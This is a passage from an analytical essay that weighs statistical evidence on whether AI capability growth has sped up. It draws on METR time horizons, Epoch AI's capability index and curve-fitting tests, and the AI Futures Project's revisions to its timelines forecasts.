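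A month of human work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Getting there would take about 18 months at the old doubling time of seven months, but only nine or ten if the faster pace METR reported in November lasts.

One reader of the essay saw a level shift in the 80% horizons, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, improve rapidly up to o3 and then return to their earlier slope, while the 50% horizons kept climbing fast. Others took this difference as a sign that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates. But the 80% horizon is fragile too. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

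The time-horizon scale can itself make the trend's slope appear to change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If underlying ability improved steadily, horizons would grow quickly through that range and then slow down. This may account for some of the growth from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to the one hour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025. It can't account for the growth from there to 12 hours in February 2026, because all of that growth was above the flat range.

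Cotra also describes how time horizons could overstate gains in ability at the long end of the scale. People usually divide a project of several months into parts that they can work on separately. If AI agents can do the same, then once they reliably manage tasks of about 80 hours, they might make continuous progress on projects of any size, and their horizons would rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability. She doubts that dividing the work will fully succeed, because people on a project benefit a lot from understanding the whole of it. A colleague suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would remove much of the effect.

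A trend's level and slope can also change together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fitted Anthropic's internal capability scores quite well with a jump at the company's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Deciding whether the extra parameters are justified requires comparing fitted curves, as Epoch AI has done for several measures of capability.

The distinction between level and slope also matters for the objection that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant ratio would be a difference in level. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would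 lag the benchmark by about 18 months but advance just as fast. Naam also makes the more damaging claim that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would mean the slopes differ too. But he had only a few months of data, and he had to answer the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

### Six models above the old line

Suppose six successive models each score two standard deviations above an old trend line. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared deviations add up to 6 × 2² = 24. If the old line were correct, a total at least that high would occur about once in 1,900 tries. A rival line drawn two standard deviations higher passes through all six points. The likelihood ratio favouring it over the old line is e^(24/2), or about 160,000, which is about 17 bits of evidence.

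If the errors instead follow a *random walk*, each model inherits the previous model's full deviation and adds a new error. The first model jumped by two standard deviations and the other five added nothing, so the squared new errors sum to 2² = 4. The likelihood ratio falls to e^(4/2), about 7.4, which is less than three bits of evidence. Even that is a maximum because the forecaster drew the rival line after seeing the points.

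Real errors are probably somewhere in between. If each model inherits a share ρ of the last deviation, and the overall spread stays the same, the total is

4 + 20 × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The first model contributes the 4. Each of the other five has a new error of 2 − 2ρ, with variance 1 − ρ², so it contributes 4(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

| Share inherited, ρ | Total | Most evidence for the higher line |
|---|---|---|
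| 0 | 24 | 17.3 bits |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 7.7 bits |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 bits |
| 1 (random walk) | 4 | 2.9 bits |

Even if errors persist from one model to the next, some results would still count strongly against the old trend line. If the six models had scored 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 standard deviations above it, each would have added a new error of 2, and the squared errors would total 24 even for a random walk. A steadily growing gap like this is strong evidence that the slope has changed, while a constant gap is evidence of a single jump.

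A constant gap across all six models is evidence against a steeper slope, and so against lasting acceleration. A theory in which every model gains another two standard deviations predicts the first jump correctly but misses the next five, so its squared errors total 5 × 2² = 20. The old slope misses only the first jump, for a total of 4. If errors follow a random walk, the results are therefore e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely under the old slope.

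Time-horizon errors are likely to persist from one model to the next. Developers build each model on what they learned from the last, so a real lead carries over. METR also uses the same tasks to estimate different models' time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. If those tasks happened to suit AI, every leading model that year would have scored too high.

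Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when METR excluded the publicly available tasks, mostly because the model had done so well on a few of them that involved optimising code and models. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores seemed legitimate. But a successor that was equally good at optimisation would get the same boost, which would look like a second surprise.

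The task lengths are another shared source of error. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the other 26. It thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have been overestimated, so the top models' horizons are probably too high. A rough correction would lower them by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In a piece for METR, a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper passed on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in the long tasks could also distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

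Testing more models on the same tasks would do little to correct these errors. New tasks can reveal them, because a lead should shrink on a fresh set to the extent that it came from a lucky choice of tasks. METR's November update made Cotra's forecast harder to score, but testing the same models on both suites would show how much of their lead over the old trend was real.

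## Epoch AI's test of whether progress has sped up

Cotra's March forecast assumed that the trend in time horizons had become steeper, which is hard to judge from a chart. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for a speed-up by fitting eight curves to the early part of four capability records and measuring how well each curve predicted the later part. The results favoured a speed-up in three of the four records. By November 2026 the best score on the broadest measure had risen further than even the faster trend implied.

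### Four measures and eight curves

That broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. One benchmark can't cover many years of progress, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later models get nearly everything right on an easy one. The index links tests of different difficulty through the models that took several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that

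score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

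The scale's units are arbitrary, since adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale's shape matters more for a test of acceleration, because stretching the top of the scale would make steady progress look like a speed-up. Ho and colleagues predicted scores about equally well with a straight line capped at 0 and 100%, so the data don't show which shape is right.

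Epoch AI's other three measures are narrower. The first is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The second is a mathematics index that applies a formula like the one above to individual contest and research-level questions. The third comes from WeirdML V2, in which models must write working machine-learning code in at most five attempts, without outside tools.

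The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new rate or both |
| Piecewise line | A straight line, or one with a bend | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
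| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speeds up without limit |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rate rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line can represent a slowdown. The other six allow only a constant or increasing pace, so the study was better suited to finding an acceleration than a plateau.

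### Forecasting from dates in the past

Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One version keeps only the models that set a record on release. Another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two have a value for every day between records. One carries the last record forward, and the other draws a straight line to the next record, which stops a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress.

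For the ECI, the test starts with data up to June 2024. The researchers fit all eight curves to those data and predict all later data. They then add one release, refit the curves and predict again, repeating this until the data run out. At each step they calculate the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) for the next release and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose the six-month error as the main measure in advance, because six months is long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test on a short record.

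Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking depended on a few models. It ranked the curves again after dropping one model at a time from the release data, or a continuous tenth of the days from the daily data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best curves. In a series of 20 or fewer releases, one such win is enough. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

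On the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study couldn't establish a precise growth rate. The choice between the lines and the curves is unimportant over six months but makes an enormous difference over several years, because a hyperbola, unlike a straight line, reaches infinity at a finite date.

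A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setup. It also notes that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

The label "reasoning" covers several changes that happened within a few months. Developers spent more computing power on each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The study shows that progress sped up around then, but not which of these changes caused it.

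### Adding up predictions one at a time

Epoch AI's procedure resembles a general method for comparing theories. By the chain rule, the probability that a theory M gives to a whole series of results is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = P(y₁ | M) × P(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

The left-hand side is M's *marginal likelihood*. Calculating it directly means averaging the likelihood of the data over every parameter value that M allows, weighted by how probable M made each value beforehand. The right-hand side gives the same number as a product of forecasts, each made one step ahead using all the earlier results. The statistician Philip Dawid called this way of judging theories *prequential*, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

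The prequential form accounts for dependence between results without a separate correction, but only if M describes that dependence correctly. A theory that treats a lasting lead as random noise will keep wrongly predicting a return to the old trend.

Suppose an invented index has been rising by an average of 2 points per release. Under the steady theory, this continues. Under the break theory, the average gain rises to 6 points at one of the next six releases, each equally likely, and stays there. Both theories have gains normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 2. Each theory's score below is the base-2 logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the gain.

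| Release | Gain | Steady theory | Break theory | Break theory's total lead, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2.33 | −2.55 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.51 | −2.85 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.51 | −2.77 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 7 | −6.83 | −3.69 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 5 | −3.95 | −2.54 | 3.73 |
| 6 | 6 | −5.21 | −2.33 | 6.61 |

The break theory loses a little on the first three releases because it assigned some probability to fast gains that didn't come. It picks up three bits on the fourth. By then the probability that the break has already happened is 93%, and the theory's later forecasts reflect this. It finishes 6.6 bits ahead, a likelihood ratio of about 98. If the last two gains had been 2 and 1, it would have finished 4.6 bits behind.

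Both theories predict the next gain from the latest score, so the jump at the fourth release counts only once.

A marginal likelihood can be difficult to calculate, and the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) is a common shortcut:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data when the model's k parameters have their best-fitting values, and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better. Half the difference between two models' BICs roughly estimates the natural logarithm of their likelihood ratio. With 12 releases, an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it raises ln L by more than ½ ln 12 = 1.24, or 1.8 bits. A bend in a line adds two parameters, its date and the new slope, so it has to improve the fit by about 3.6 bits. This threshold is approximate, because the usual derivation of BIC assumes that the likelihood changes smoothly with each parameter, which may not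 be true for the date of a bend.

BIC can also be very unreliable if the observations repeat one another. For example, if we spread 12 releases over 1,000 days by carrying each score forward, most days repeat the day before. The apparent improvement from adding a bend then grows roughly 80-fold, while the penalty per parameter rises only from 1.24 to 3.45, so BIC would favor a bend in almost any such series. Epoch AI used BIC only to decide whether the piecewise line should bend, then judged that curve by its forecasts like the others, which limits the effect of this problem.

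*Cross-validation* tests a model on data not used to fit it. The ordinary version hides observations at random, which works poorly for a time series. A model can easily fill in a hidden score for June if it was fitted to the scores for May and July, and a very wiggly curve may do this best while giving absurd forecasts for the following year. Epoch AI instead used *leave-future-out validation*, which hides everything after a certain date.

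Its scores still can't be read as likelihood ratios. Root mean square error doesn't depend on how confident a forecast was. The six-month windows also overlap, so a surprising model released in December affects the error of every forecast made since June. With monthly releases, that is about six forecasts. The study therefore shows which curves forecast best, but not how much readers should change their odds on a speed-up.

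### What the forecasts still share

Leave-future-out validation doesn't remove every kind of dependence. Using only record-setting models also biases the data, because it keeps models that scored too high by luck and drops those that scored too low. As more companies release models, there are more chances for a lucky score. If ten equally good models compete where two did before, the expected record rises by about one standard deviation of the measurement error, or about 1 to 1.5 ECI points judging by the intervals for early reasoning models. That is too little to explain the speed-up, since Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

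There are also few records just before the break. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. The record-only series therefore has no new observation for most of that year, and the old slope is estimated from few models. The version with all the main releases is a useful check on this, and Epoch AI found that its broad conclusions held in all four versions. Those versions share many of the same models, so their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on how the data were prepared, but it doesn't count as four separate confirmations.

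"Three of four" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measures overlap. Ho and colleagues list FrontierMath, the hardest level of MATH and a mock contest exam among the benchmarks for the ECI's method, and the mathematics index also uses all three. METR's time horizon uses different tasks but many of the same models. If the forecast errors on the three measures had an average correlation of 0.6, the measures would count as about 1.4 independent ones.

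WeirdML is part of the same list, so its conflicting result isn't fully independent either. But it is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the speed-up, that reinforcement learning helps wherever a computer can check the answers, because WeirdML tests code and scores it automatically. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained for this setup, which is a reasonable auxiliary assumption, but one made after the result was known. Ho and colleagues provide a weak test of a similar idea. They compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading companies had reported with those estimated from benchmarks the companies had not reported, including WeirdML. Models came out only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about three ECI points, and a random division of the benchmarks could easily have produced a gap that large.

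WeirdML's short record may be a better explanation. Its first forecasts start from January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set an ECI record. Every curve was therefore fitted to data that already included some reasoning models, and a straight line could partly fit the jump in their scores. Suppose a straight line would win on such a short series 80% of the time without a speed-up and 50% of the time with one. Its win would then shift the odds against a speed-up on WeirdML by a factor of only 1.6.

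The most serious problem is that the idea for the winning curve came from hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had already linked faster growth to the rise of reasoning models. The April study then tested a curve with a break for reasoning models on much of the same data. Each fit used only earlier scores, but a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to draw a separate line for a kind of model that didn't yet exist. Even in late 2024, she would have had to guess whether a reasoning model would set the next record in order to choose a line.

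In the invented series, a forecaster who looks at all six gains and then puts the break at the fourth release gets a likelihood ratio of 403, or 8.7 bits. The break theory in the table got 6.6 bits because its probability was divided among six possible dates, so choosing the date afterwards overstates the evidence by about two bits. Choosing the type of break afterwards overstates it by more, because the forecaster could have drawn many other curves. Testing the curve on models released after someone proposed it avoids both problems.

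### A break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a speed-up without specifying its date in advance. They used a simple form of *change-point detection*, which estimates when a series started to behave differently. They fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' capabilities, let the computer choose the date of the bend, and compared the slopes on either side. They counted the change as an acceleration if the new slope was at least twice the old one.

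Capability rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so these rates are about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The rate increased 1.95-fold, just under the threshold. This narrow miss is hardly evidence against a speed-up, because under almost any theory that allows a ratio of 1.95, a ratio of 2.05 is about as likely. Forecasters should therefore use the measured ratio and ignore whether it passed the threshold.

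Crossing the threshold would not have been strong evidence either. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the record. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that progress had sped up by at most 1/0.38 = 2.6, which is 1.4 bits of evidence. The method is useful for early warning, since with moderate noise it detected a simulated doubling of the pace within two or three months, but Ho and colleagues advise combining it with other evidence. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports false-positive rates of 5–15% for a method for detecting a more extreme pattern, in which the acceleration itself keeps rising. Orban tested it only on simulated series,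 so its error rate on real benchmark scores is unknown.

The date seems too early for reasoning models to be the cause, since o1-mini appeared five months later. This may be because the fitted line can bend but can't jump. Suppose progress jumped in September 2024 and also became 8 points a year faster. The line can account for the jump by bending early. If the jump was about 3.3 points (8 × 5/12), the new trend, extended backwards, meets the old one five months before the jump. A jump of that size is plausible, as Epoch AI's later study also found one when it allowed separate lines.

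Epoch AI's earlier analysis gives nearly the same result, a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It used the same index and largely the same scores, so it doesn't independently confirm the Rosetta Stone paper's finding. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. This result adds more evidence because it is based on different tasks.

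### A curve that levels off

The first half of an S-curve, before growth slows, can look exponential for years. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as continued exponential growth. They used the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

Their simplest curve has a ceiling γ and depends on the release date d:

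h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first, but its growth slows after the inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which was already in the past.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. As one component levels off, growth in another can continue the trend, so a series of temporary gains can look like a single exponential. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their model's forecasts are similar to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off.

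The simple S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They calculated both errors from data used to fit the curves, and the S-curve has an extra parameter. They also fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits their logarithms. Squared errors in raw minutes depend almost entirely on the strongest models. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon adds 144 squared minutes, while a 50% error on a five-minute horizon adds about six. Ge and colleagues present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

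Newer models provide a better test of the simple S-curve. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection point, had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks. If the curve passes close to that result, it had already passed half its ceiling by then, so the ceiling is no more than about 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, exceeded that with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5.3. The Opus 4.6 figures come from the revised tasks, on which GPT-5 also scored higher, but the estimate is too far above the ceiling for the change in tasks to explain the gap.

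### The records of November 2026

Almost seven months after Epoch AI's study, new ECI scores gave the competing trends a test on models that nobody had used to design the curves. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data, shows the record rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 set that record on its release on 9 November 2026. Simple extrapolations to that date give:

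| Trend | Points a year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning pace, continued from GPT-4 | 6 | 144 |
| One line through GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 12 | 166 |
| Ho and colleagues' main forecast, from GPT-5 | 13 | 166 |
| Epoch AI's reasoning trend, through the first four reasoning records | 14 | 168 |
| Ho and colleagues' pace after April 2024, from GPT-5 | 16 | 171 |

The record was 30 points above what the old pace predicted, which leaves little doubt that progress is faster than it was among non-reasoning models. It is much weaker evidence on whether the change was sudden. The reasoning trend and a single straight line fitted through late 2025 both gave forecasts that were too low, and the single line's forecast was only two points below the other because it already includes a year of fast progress.

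If forecasts a year ahead have a standard deviation of 3 points, the misses of 8 and 6 points favour the reasoning trend over the single line by a factor of e^((8² − 6²)/18), or about 4.7, which is a little over two bits of evidence. The comparison is biased toward the reasoning trend, because Epoch AI estimated its slope in September 2026 with most of the year's models already included. Ho and colleagues' forecast is a cleaner test because they published it in 2025. Their 95% interval for the growth rate was equivalent to about 11 to 16 ECI points a year, and the top of that range gives a forecast of 170.

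Part of the excess may come from changes in the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November listed it at 169. Adding benchmarks or test results can change the estimates for existing models. If all scores at the top of the scale rose by three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the earlier version, and the ratio between the two trends would fall from 4.7 to 2.4. As with METR's new tasks, a forecaster should refit the old trend to scores from the same version of the index before deciding how far the new record exceeds it.

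A single number also can't show differences between fields. Lee's separate indices put Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI about a week after its release. But a faster rise on the index doesn't guarantee similar progress at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

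The ECI gives a rough check on the S-curves too. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A ceiling of 276 minutes corresponds to a capability of 2.76 units, or about 153 ECI points. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 by November 2025, and the record has risen by about 20 points since. The formula becomes unreliable for scores far above those of the models it was based on. It converts 174 points into a horizon of about 124 hours, whereas METR reported 27 hours on its new tasks. But the simple S-curve's ceiling is close to the range where the formula worked.

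The November scores are weaker evidence against the two-component model, because its forecast had diverged from the exponential only four months earlier. The ECI record kept rising during those months, and METR reported that time horizons were doubling faster than before, so neither measure shows the predicted slowdown yet. Ge and colleagues also say that progress will level off without new breakthroughs as large as reasoning. This prediction can be tested only if they specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how high the curve can go without one.

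## The AI Futures Project's repeated changes of forecast

Epoch AI could test its curves on later scores because each curve gave a definite forecast. People revise their forecasts, so it is harder to tell whether they are learning from evidence or following the news. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who had underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2022, have left an unusually full record of their revisions. At the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they publish their forecast dates, the model behind those dates and their reasons for each change. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they moved their dates for human-level AI several years later, but by November 2026 they had reversed the whole change.

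*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median for AGI (the date by which he gave it a 50% chance) when he began writing, as Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, 2027 was only the team's most likely single year for AGI, and their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing that year with the team's updated medians.

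In the table, AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's term for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
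| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) |

Other forecasters moved in the same direction in 2025. Wiblin (2026) describes forecasters shifting to short timelines after the first reasoning models, then back to longer ones in the second half of the year. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, who thought progress that year had been only somewhat faster than usual.

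### Corrections to the model

The original model, in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding of a leading company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length such a coder would need. It gave a 45% weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. That choice greatly affects the forecast, because if the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 5/0.1 = 50 months.

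In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the project's model. Titotal argued that a model needs either a strong conceptual basis or a good fit to existing data before anyone acts on it, and that this one had neither. According to the critique, many different curves fit the past horizons, the model gave too much weight to the superexponential one, and it produced implausible values for earlier years when run backwards. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

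The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged a bug in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research. Fixing it pushed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder back by nine months. Together with other corrections, some of them prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median arrival date from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and his colleagues hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it, and titotal was right that this test was valuable, since it might have exposed the bug.

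The AI Futures Project's forecasters defended superexponential growth in time horizons, and now think they gave it too little weight. Time horizons are measured in human working time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A trend can reach infinity in finite time only if the doublings become shorter. This is a good argument that growth must speed up before such an AI arrives, but it doesn't establish when the speedup happens, and the forecast date depends on that. The forecasters defended acting on a shaky model on the grounds that the alternative was intuition alone, which they trusted less.

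In December 2025 they replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the two using Lifland's median parameters. The old model, with superexponential growth, gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The five years break down roughly as follows:

| Reason for the later date | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than predicted | 0.6 years | New data |
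| Other parameter estimates | 0.4 years | Mostly judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years | Rebuilt model |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year | Rebuilt model |

New capability results therefore account for about an eighth of the delay. That share doesn't reflect Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50% success, because the forecasting model used only time horizons at 80% success.

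The forecasters always weighed the model's dates against their own judgment. In April 2025 the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had errors he hadn't found. This allowance proved justified and left him less to correct later. Kokotajlo felt full automation of coding was no more than five years away, but decided his intuition was probably wrong and went mostly with the new model.

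### Separating the April change

By April 2026 the AI Futures Project was forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lose all its human software engineers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4. If nothing else changed, that would shorten the remaining wait by about a year, from about 46 months after January 2026 to about 34. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, and less if the doublings keep getting shorter. Together, the two changes roughly account for the 17 or 18 months.

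Most of the one-year change in the forecast probably didn't come from new data. Remeasuring the same models on METR's revised tasks had alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a month. The new evidence was that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the fast trend. This mattered somewhat because Kokotajlo had thought in December that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

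Kokotajlo lowered the requirement as a judgement based on how impressive Opus 4.6 was. But the model's score was already included in the trend. Using the model again is fair if it was more useful than its time horizon would suggest, since that is evidence about how useful a model with a given horizon is. If it was only as useful as its horizon would suggest, he counted the same evidence twice. Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although he listed no such change to his requirement. However, his forecast started at a later date, so the same percentage cut moved it by more months.

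### Three methods and one forecaster

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published another update on the AI Futures Project's blog. Their forecasts hardly changed, but in addition to time horizons they now had two other ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive. One used the leading AI company's revenue, and the other used *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI companies' software engineers.

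The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full model works on the same principle but adds slower growth in computing power and the effects of automated research.

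Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters before calculating the dates, so he hadn't tuned them to make the methods agree, and the agreement made him slightly more confident.

All three methods, though, run inside the same model, with the same projections of computing power, staff and algorithmic progress, so if AI research speeds up more than the model predicts, all three dates are too late. Each method also needs a guess about the level that corresponds to an automated coder, and Kokotajlo made all three guesses. Someone who already expects the milestone in about two years may find levels two years away the most plausible, even without calculating the dates. With revenue growing sixfold a year, a tenfold change in the guessed level moves the date by 15 months. For uplift, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested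 a doubling time of about 3.5 months once corrected for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, which moved the date from November 2027 to May 2028. The team acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own parameters.

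Suppose each method's date has a standard error of 24 months, and the errors of any two methods have correlation r. The first two results below come from the formula for correlated forecast errors used earlier for the MATH and MMLU misses. The last column is the chance that all three dates fall within six months of one another.

| Correlation, r | Equivalent independent methods | Standard error of the average | Chance of such close agreement |
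|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 14 months | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 months | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 22 months | 8% |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 24 months | 29% |

If the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the methods makes the forecast only 7% more precise than using one. Close agreement is about 17 times as likely when the correlation is 0.95 as when the methods are independent. So if the errors are as large as assumed, close agreement is mostly evidence that the methods share them. Agreement could justify more confidence if it meant that each method was more accurate than anyone thought, but the forecaster would need another reason to believe that. Kokotajlo was about right to say "slightly" but wrong to say "independently".

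### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo also noticed a "convergence" with a fourth method, which was to check how closely reality was following *AI 2027*. He led the writing of that scenario, so this check also depends on his earlier judgement.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 75% means that reality takes 16 months to cover what the scenario covers in 12. They put the overall pace at 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% after further data in July. Their August update gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

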